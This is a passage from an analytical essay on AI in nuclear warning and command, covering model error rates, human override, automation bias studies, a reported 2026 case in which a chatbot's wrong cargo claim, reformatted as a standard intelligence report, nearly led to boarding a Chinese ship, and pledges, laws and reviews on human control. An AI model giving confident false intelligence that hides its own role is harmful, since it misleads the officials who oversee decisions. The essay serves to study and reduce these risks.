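Newer models do very well on simple questions. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then measured how often a model got all 16 answers right when asked four similar questions four times each. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. It gave 16 correct answers in a row more often than the 70% (0.978^16) expected if its errors were random, because it tended to fail on the same questions every time. Four tries at each question raised its chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

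A second model would help more, but not as much as an independent check should. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed on the same question. In one case, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version of a spatial puzzle.

These figures probably understate how well models handle everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People working alone and without tools also made mistakes, answering 91% of a sample of the questions correctly. But 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly in judging positions and directions or counting objects, skills that matter for reading satellite images and warning displays. A detector built for one kind of sensor might do much better than a general-purpose model.

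The 1,544 routine conferences that officers held in 1979 to evaluate sensor data give a rough idea of how accurate a warning system would need to be. A model that classified 98% of these events correctly would misclassify about 31 a year. To have a 99% chance of classifying every event correctly for ten years, it could misclassify only about one event in 1.5 million. Engineers would need to test it on more than a million events without an error to have even 50% confidence that it met this standard, and they have no real nuclear attacks to include in the tests.

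That error rate is similar to the one-in-a-million limit for a warhead in an accident, but misjudging an event does not launch anything, and other sensors and people could still catch the mistake. A model with 98% accuracy could be useful as one source among several but would be unacceptable as the only one.

### Could AI make an accident less likely?

American warning systems that process infrared and radar data are already highly automated. Long argues that AI could compare new data with records of past launches and with intelligence about an enemy's readiness. Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing system, but the essay gives no error rates for either.

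The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support part of this argument. A program that continuously compared the displayed missile counts with direct sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, and it would not have needed AI. AI would be more useful for ambiguous readings, such as a falling rocket body that looks like a missile.

If one AI model processes both satellite and radar data and gives officers a single answer, its mistakes affect both sources, as a fault in a shared computer would. It would be safer to add the model as an extra check and keep sending each sensor's data directly to the command posts. Even then, officers might give the model's answer too much weight.

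Hays suggests that clearer warning data could give leaders more time to confer. AI could shorten the analysis, but it cannot make radar detect missiles beyond the horizon, so confirming a distant launch would still take time. Leaders would also have to use the saved time to deliberate. One participant in the February 2026 meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis by leaving room for diplomacy. If military planners come to believe that AI lets them respond faster, leaders will lose the extra minutes.

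Maintenance is a better first use for AI. A model that detected a circuit card behaving oddly might have prevented the 2010 failure in Wyoming, and if it missed the card, the crews would have been no worse off. But false alarms are a problem here too. Suppose a model monitors 10,000 parts, ten of which are about to fail, and it catches nine of those but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy parts. Crews would inspect about 109 parts to find nine bad ones. Those inspections carry risk, since maintenance work led to both the Wyoming failure and the 1964 accident near Vale. Crews should therefore confirm a suspected fault remotely, where they can, before anyone opens a silo.

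## Whether a person can override a machine in time

Putting a person in charge of a machine protects against its errors only if that person can stop it. The person has to notice that something is wrong, have time to act, have both the authority and a physical means to stop the action, and have information that doesn't come from the same faulty source as the machine's. If each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9^4).

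| Condition | False warning | False launch command | Automatic launch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | Officers can compare the warning with other data | Crews can see an unexpected launch vote, but a fault inside a silo may give no sign | Officers cut off from their leaders may see only the sensor readings |
| Time | Minutes | About 30 minutes after a single vote, but less than a minute once the countdown starts | Depends on whether the designers included a pause |
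| Authority and means | The president can decline to launch | Other crews can send an inhibit command if only one center has voted and the network works | Operators can refuse if the launch needs their help |
| Independent information | Sensor data that bypasses the fault | A call to headquarters or another center | Possibly none |

A false warning is the easiest of these to stop, because nothing launches until a person gives an order. If the president is confused, asleep or unreachable, no order is given. A fully automatic system would launch in the same situation unless someone intervened.

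Human override offers little protection against a fault close to the rocket motor, because nobody could diagnose a false command and respond during a countdown of less than a minute. The protection has to be in place already, like the enable switch that keeps power from the igniter.

### How many minutes a president would have

*Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (Wright, Hartung and Gronlund, 2020) breaks down the time available for launching American land-based missiles on warning of a Russian attack. The table converts its figures into minutes after the enemy launch. The submarine column applies the same durations to the shorter flight of a submarine-launched missile.

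| Step | Land-based missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Officers assess the warning | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Senior leaders confer | 7–10 | 7–10 |
| The president hears the options and decides | 10–20 | No time left |
| Officers send the order | 20–22 | 10–12 |
| Crews launch the missiles | 22–25 | 12–15 |
| Warheads arrive | 30 | 15 |

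Wright and colleagues give the flight times, the three minutes for detection, the four for assessment, and the president's maximum of ten, which includes a briefing of no more than one minute. They allow "a few minutes" for the conference and "a couple" for sending the order, which appear in the table as three and two minutes. The three minutes for the crews is Bruce Blair's upper estimate from his time as a launch officer, reported by the National Security Archive.

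The missiles need time to get clear of the explosions, so the five minutes left over in the first column are not really spare. A 1975 study by the research organization RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, or at minute 27 on this clock.

Other estimates differ a lot. A Cold War study by the defense company McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for the crews, so that none would launch before the others were ready, and another four for decoding and transmitting messages. The president would then have only five minutes to decide, ending at minute 15. Blair, who had practiced launching on warning about a hundred times, thought the 11-minute figure was out of date by the early 1970s. At the other extreme, a Commander James Martin told a government advisory committee around 1970 that there were "about 20 minutes in there"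 for a decision, which seems to leave very little time for everything else.

In the submarine column, the president has no time to decide if assessment and conference together take seven minutes. If they took three, the president would have four. Wright and colleagues conclude that the United States might not be able to launch its land-based missiles before submarine missiles hit them. A warhead launched from off the coast could also reach Washington sooner than it could reach silos in Montana.

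Past false alarms give some idea of how much people can do in this time. In November 1979, officers took six to eight minutes to judge the warning false, which is within the time in either column. The alert on June 6, 1980, lasted 17 minutes, longer than the submarine missile's flight.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said the launch process "is designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. Agahi suggests that AI could help by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings and alerting operators to faulty sensors. But she points out that judging whether a launch is a threat, unlike detecting it, takes political and military context that an AI may lack. In 1995, for example, Russian radars correctly detected the launch of a Norwegian rocket, but that did not show whether it was a threat.

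### Why nobody can recall a missile

Bombers can be called back after takeoff. According to the National Security Archive, a National Security Council planning board noted this advantage around 1960 and doubted that American policy would ever allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone.

A missile cannot turn around because its motors soon burn out. Minuteman's three main stages burn for about three minutes in all, and the warhead coasts for most of the flight. Stopping it would require destroying or disabling it.

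During a test flight, safety officers track the missile and, if it goes wrong, can send a coded radio signal that sets off explosive charges on the rocket. The Air Force destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III this way over the Pacific in November 2023. Missiles on alert have no such system. The usual reason given is that an enemy who learned the code could destroy the whole force in flight, and a fault in the receiver could destroy a missile that was supposed to reach its target.

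The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 that operational missiles should carry a coded destruct system to stop unauthorized launches. Charges on the rocket alone would help for only the first few minutes, before the warhead separates, which is less than the six to eight minutes officers needed in 1979. A device on the warhead could work for most of a 30-minute flight, but engineers would have to fit it without weakening the warhead's electrical barriers.

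Even a reliable self-destruct device would not fully undo a launch. The country in the missile's path would have seen the launch and begun deciding how to respond. It would have to believe a message that the warheads were about to destroy themselves, and it might already have launched its own missiles. Leaders might also be quicker to fire if they thought they could change their minds. Still, losing a few missiles to a hacked destruct code would be much less harmful than a mistaken nuclear attack, so the case against the device depends on whether engineers could keep one stolen code from disabling the entire force.

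### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can prevent an override even when there is plenty of time, because the person never decides that one is needed.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that always worked, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could have checked it against the gauges.

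In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who faced no real consequences, so the results may not apply to trained officers. But they suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer worse at catching its mistakes.

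In January 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school reported three studies in which almost 1,400 people answered puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first study, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. The chatbot's answers still affected accuracy when participants were under time pressure.

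The accuracy figures in this research show that people followed the AI's wrong answers, which they may have believed. The figures don't show that people relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, as Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) says. The article also cites a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default behavior made people more confident while "bringing them no closer to the truth."

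In Shaw and Nave's figures, accuracy rises 25 percentage points when the chatbot is right and falls 15 when it is wrong, so using it raises average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that meets this threshold is worth using for puzzles, but average accuracy is a poor way to judge a nuclear adviser, because one false warning that people believe could do more harm than any number of correct answers could make up for.

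People also override machines more easily when they know how the machines fail. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, argue that Petrov could reject the Soviet warning in 1983 because he understood the satellite system and its weaknesses. An official who sees only a machine-learning model's estimate, such as a 94% chance of a launch, has no comparable basis for rejecting it.

The number of decisions also matters. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, with the help of an AI command system called Maven. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, although planners may have reviewed many of them beforehand. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The likely cause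 was outdated data in the system, and Maven's exact role is still in dispute. More review time might not have helped if the reviewers were looking at the same outdated data.

### Rejecting a correct warning

A person who can override a machine can also dismiss a correct warning. On December 7, 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft less than an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The lieutenant who took their call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. He had an innocent explanation that fit the data, as officers often do when they correctly dismiss a false alarm.

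Telling officers to be more skeptical makes them less likely to believe a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real attack. Suppose they could combine all their evidence into a single score. False alarms average 0 and real attacks average 2, and the scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Officers believe a warning if it scores | False alarms they believe | Real attacks they reject |
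|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Above 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Above 3 | 0.1% | 84% |
| Above 2, with better evidence that raises the average for real attacks to 4 | 2% | 2% |

Only better evidence, shown in the last row, reduces both errors. It could come from another kind of sensor or from waiting to see whether the first sensor keeps tracking the missile, but either usually takes time.

Believing a false warning is worse than rejecting a real one, because it could lead officers and the president to start a nuclear war. If officers rejected a real warning, the United States would lose the chance to launch its land-based missiles before they were hit, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate. This favors treating warnings with skepticism, as long as the country can retaliate without launching quickly.

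Frequent false alarms make a real warning easier to dismiss, as Defense Secretary Brown feared in 1980. An enemy could exploit this by causing harmless alarms until officers got used to dismissing them.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated within the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An AI chatbot had produced the report's main claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

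*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the standard format for intelligence reports, so it looked like any other report.

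The analyst did not catch the mistake, and commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) puts the discovery "shortly before" the planned operation, without giving a time.

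It is not publicly known who ordered the closer look or what made them suspicious, and Keating notes that CNN's story does not explain how the error came to light. If a required check found the mistake, the safeguards worked, though late. But if someone found it only because they were curious, the next false report might get through. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

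Boarding the ship would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have required several more decisions in Washington and Beijing. In the opinion of one source who spoke to CNN, the episode "almost started a war".

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, although the public accounts don't show whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer badly or not at all. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

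The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A rough note saying "the chatbot thinks this is nuclear equipment" would have invited questions. The standard format hid the chatbot's role, and everyone who read the report relied on the same unverified answer. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no common standard for catching them.

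The override worked because the conditions were unusually favorable. The original intelligence still existed separately from the AI's version. The cargo ship was slow, officials had the authority to stop the operation, and the aircraft could return to base. A president deciding on a missile launch would have perhaps ten minutes and could not reverse the decision. If an AI summary misled that president, people who had the raw data and already routinely checked it would have to catch the error before the briefing.

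### Would it be safer to wait?

Ending plans to launch on warning would give people more time. Wright and colleagues want the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert immediately, remove launch-on-warning options from its war plans and adopt a slower decision process. Ultimately, they would retire these missiles.

To take the missiles off alert, crews would use a safety switch already in each silo. Besides protecting against false warnings, this physical disconnection inside the silo would block a false launch command, whether it came from a short circuit, a hacker or an AI. Someone would presumably have to visit each silo to reverse it, and that delay is intentional.

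Nazir and Imtiaz describe a less drastic proposal called "default-to-delay", in which a warning system that receives unusual data would automatically slow the process down. This would have suited June 1980, when the missile counts changed erratically. But an enemy that knew about the rule could create strange readings just before an attack to use up the defender's time, so the delay is much safer for a country that can wait.

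Defenders of launch on warning reply that waiting exposes the missiles to destruction and so might tempt an enemy to attack. Before he became defense secretary, Harold Brown wrote that the ability to launch on clear warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In 1968 Strategic Air Command's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarine missiles would explode above the silos to keep the American missiles from launching. The planners thought firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

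Not all defenders of launch on warning want a president to use it. RAND's analysts recommended having the ability for its deterrent value without announcing a policy of using it. The Reagan administration similarly decided not to rely on it irrevocably, but to leave Soviet planners uncertain. This uncertainty has deterrent value because an attacker has to consider the worst case. But the same equipment and drills also make a mistaken launch possible, whatever the president privately intends.

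Critics inside the government made this point for decades. In 1969 a White House briefing paper called firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible", partly because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views, thought firing on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. McDonnell Douglas's analysts were less worried and considered the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That holds only if no computer, test tape or AI model sits between both sensors and the people reading them.

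Odom, the White House adviser who wanted to cancel the option in 1979, also objected to it on military grounds. Missiles launched on warning would strike Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later.

The argument about losing the missiles was stronger when land-based missiles were the most accurate and the Pentagon could not reliably contact submarines. Neither is still true. In 2020 the United States had about 900 warheads on submarine missiles and 400 on land-based ones, and eight to ten of its 14 missile submarines were typically at sea. A 2018 government review called submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable". An attacker who destroyed every silo would still face a devastating response from the submarines.

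Supporters of land-based missiles also argue that they force Russia to use many warheads on the silos and would be a backup if submarines became easy to find. Wright and colleagues answer that missiles off alert would serve both purposes, because Russia would still have to destroy them to prevent their return to alert. This answer is convincing if submarines become vulnerable over years, but less so in a sudden crisis, when returning the missiles to alert could look like preparation for a first strike. Wright and colleagues recognize this danger, which is why they also want to remove the launch options from the war plans.

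Their proposal would not stop Russia from launching on a false warning. They argue that it would make the United States safer even if Russia did nothing in return, which seems right because a mistaken American launch would almost certainly bring Russian retaliation.

The risk to leaders is a better argument against waiting. Submarines can survive an attack, but they need an order, and a president who waits in Washington might be killed before giving one. Solving this problem requires getting the president or a successor to safety, protecting the communication links, and settling in advance who can give an order if the president is dead. The airborne command posts exist partly for this purpose. Faster missiles would not solve the problem. Passing authority to more people brings back some risk of unauthorized use, but those people could wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before acting.

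George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized the high-alert posture, but neither changed it. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

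## What governments have promised and what the law requires

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons, but no treaty requires it. Their statements cover different steps between a warning and a launch. The quotations in this table come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Several are from documents for the review conferences of the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes only the first five countries as nuclear weapon states.

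| Country | What it has said | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 NPT report: a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Informing and executing |
| Britain | 2022 paper with France and the United States: "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Informing and executing |
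| France | The same 2022 paper, which its 2026 NPT report mentions again | Informing and executing |
| China | November 2024, with the United States: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". November 2025 white paper: humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems | The decision, and weapons systems in general terms |
| Russia | 2026 NPT report: human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
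| India | February 2026: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", and endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats the wording of the 2022 paper | Decisions, and less directly informing and executing |
| Israel | No known statement | Nothing |
| North Korea | No known statement | Nothing |

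The Russian and Indian statements are recent. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 report by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. It also quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is weaker than a promise never to do it.

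Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily publish a pledge about controlling them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, by contrast, provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This may only mean that officers would carry out a prepared plan without waiting for a new order, but the wording could also allow a machine to launch the strike.

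### The decision and the steps around it

Presidents Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI misread sensor data and a president launched missiles because of it, a human would still have made the decision, and both countries would have kept their word. The 2022 paper goes further because it also covers the steps before and after the decision. On a plain reading, the two kinds of wording would treat these uses of AI differently:

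| Use of AI | Pledge about the decision only | Pledge about informing and executing |
|---|---|---|
| AI orders a launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| AI judges whether a warning is real, then the president decides | Allowed | A person must take part in the judgment |
| AI selects the strike plans that the president sees | Allowed | A person must take part in the selection |
| Software passes the president's order straight to the missiles, with no crew | Allowed | Ruled out |

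The steps that inform a decision matter most now, because militaries are adding AI to them. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret huge amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report left out those four words, so one officer somewhere in the process might now satisfy the promise, which previously required a person at every critical action. The administration may just have wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation.

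Even the older promise is easy to satisfy formally, since the analyst who passed on a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship in 2026 was a human involved in informing a decision. "Human control" is even vaguer. Su and colleagues point out that governments may differ on whether it means a human in the loop or a human on the loop. Russia's phrase might even fit a fully automatic version of Perimeter, because Russian leaders could argue that they had exercised the "decisive" judgment when they switched it on.

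### Why a statement of policy is not a prohibition

The US Congress put a version of the pledge into law in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the "principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so failing to object would not count. The clause covers the execution of an order but not the warnings and advice that lead to one.

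Officials can cite a statement of policy as evidence of what Congress wants when they argue over a design or a budget. But the clause does not name a forbidden system, cut off funding or set a penalty. If the Pentagon began building an automatic launch system, its lawyers could argue about whether the system "compromised" a principle, whereas under a prohibition the official who approved the system would be breaking the law.

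In 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced bills to bar federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The bills did not pass. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a direct ban into its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the AI language came from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto.

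The draft is much stronger than Section 1638, but it also addresses the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on June 2 would. Under the committee's text, a president could lawfully respond to an AI's report of an attack by ordering a strike on targets an AI had picked.

The word "decision" could also be ambiguous. A warhead's fuze sets it off at a preset point, without anyone deciding at that moment. Lawyers would presumably say the fuze carries out a decision people have already made. But they could say the same about a computer that launches missiles once certain conditions are met, if a president had approved those conditions beforehand. Congress could close this gap by requiring a person to make the decision after the attack is detected.

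The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons in general is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. The Senate draft would make this more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would have the department's testing office check performance under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

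President Trump's national-security AI memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. It gave the department until September 3 to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The Pentagon's leaders could still rewrite the updated directive without asking Congress, because it is an internal order. Su and colleagues also note that the directive sets a lower standard for conventional weapons than the American pledge sets for nuclear ones. Revising the directive would therefore not necessarily change what the government has promised about a nuclear launch.

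### The votes at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies. It also puts the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

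The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Britain, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan, which are not among the opponents, apparently abstained. The committee vote on November 6 was 115 to 8, with the same opponents except the Central African Republic, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

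The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution on nuclear command, which seems odd because it was so close to their own pledge and mentioned the British and French commitments approvingly. The American delegation said it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar text a year earlier, because it feared the resolution would start a process leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with that outlook.

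That does not explain the votes of Britain and France, which did not oppose the broader resolution. They may have objected to the scope of the nuclear one. Their 2022 promise covers actions critical to a decision, while the Assembly demanded control over whole command systems and asked governments to report on them. The text also refers repeatedly to eliminating nuclear weapons, which these governments resist in other UN votes. Voting against the resolution therefore does not amount to supporting automatic launch, though it does suggest that these governments want to decide for themselves what their promise means. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

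Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the broader resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first held under the UN on military AI. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended that November with a weak agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

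At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). But countries without nuclear weapons have not always welcomed the principle. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped it from a 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support. Some officials worried that praising human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

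### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Software is much harder to inspect than silos, which satellites can photograph, or missiles, which inspectors can count. A government could show visitors a launch system that needs a person's approval, then install different software after they left. It could also require a person's approval in peacetime and remove that requirement in a crisis with a single switch or command.

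It is hard to prove whether an automatic system is on or off, because a serious inspection would require access to some of a country's most secret equipment. An inspector who learned how a warning system identifies an attack might also learn how to deceive or disable it, so even a government with nothing to hide would have good reason to refuse.

How people behave is the hardest thing to verify, and even full access to the software wouldn't reveal it. If officers had approved 100 of an AI's assessments in a row, inspectors couldn't tell from the records whether the officers had checked each one carefully and found it correct or had approved them all without looking.

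A commitment to keep a launch circuit physically disconnected until a person closes a switch is relatively easy to check, because an inspector can see the gap without reading any code. Governments could also exchange information about drills, staffing and procedures. This would not prove compliance, but it would complicate cheating. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, finds that states have not yet agreed on definitions or a way to enforce their commitments, and have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

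### Turning the pledge into rules

Governments need to agree on definitions first, because they mean different things by "nuclear command". According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American term also covers warning, planning and force management. A promise to keep AI out of "nuclear command" could therefore allow an AI warning system in one country and forbid it in the other. An agreement would need to list the actions that require a person, such as declaring a warning valid, choosing a strike plan and sending the order, and specify what information that person must see besides the AI's conclusion.

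Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they believe nobody yet operates. They would consider extending it to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call a system conventional and arm it with a nuclear warhead later. Whether the ban would cover Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would depend on how it defined an autonomous nuclear weapon, because a person could order the launch but the drone would then travel a long way by itself.

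Kimball proposes technical talks about automated "firebreaks", which would block any AI action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are a good idea for links that AI should never use, such as a connection from a warning program to a launch system. They are harder to apply to advice, because a program would have to recognize which sentence in a report might lead a president toward war. A software firebreak could also fail or block a valid order. Leaving out the connection is simpler and easier to inspect.

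Testing standards would cover the remaining uses. Su and colleagues recommend thorough testing, regular reviews and stricter requirements for riskier systems, similar to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The tests should include the people as well as the software. Examiners could plant errors in an AI's output during exercises and count how many the officers catch. If officers caught exactly 90% of such errors, their chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. Catching all 29 would therefore give examiners about 95% confidence that the officers' real rate was above 90%, provided the exercises resembled a crisis and the officers did not know which ones contained an error.

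Militaries could run this test today, but they could not test whether a system meets a one-in-a-billion safety limit. The test would let a government measure human control and use a poor result to decide where to add an independent check. It would not establish that people are reliable enough for nuclear war, and 90% reliability is clearly not enough for one person acting alone.

Kimball also wants nuclear states to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. He would start with a formal and preferably binding commitment from the major nuclear powers to human control.

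### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for weaknesses in its own nuclear system without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Fletcher's committee carried out a similar review of Minuteman in 1961.

Congress ordered a broader review in the defense act for fiscal 2022. It covered the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, the command system and the equipment that detects and assesses attacks, with particular attention to cyber threats. The scope was sensible because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in warning equipment, which a review of the weapons alone would have missed. The public knows little about the findings. Su and colleagues recommend that any future review also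 examine technical failures of AI models.

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. She argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. Commercial companies also develop most advanced AI outside direct government control. Their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so neither group is well placed to find the dangers alone.

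Her argument for looking beyond the launch decision is convincing. Reviewers who asked only whether an AI could fire a missile might approve a system in which one faulty model produced the intelligence summary, the target list and the damage estimate. To catch this, they would need to trace every place where an AI's output reaches someone in the chain, then ask what would happen if that output were wrong and who would have the information to notice.

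Reviews also have limits. The results are usually secret, so another country may learn only that a review took place. The military can also ignore recommendations, as the Air Force did with some before the 2010 failure in Wyoming. Developers update AI models far more often than the military replaces a missile, so an accurate review may describe software that is no longer in use a few months later. Governments would need to repeat the relevant tests after each update, before anyone relies on the new version.
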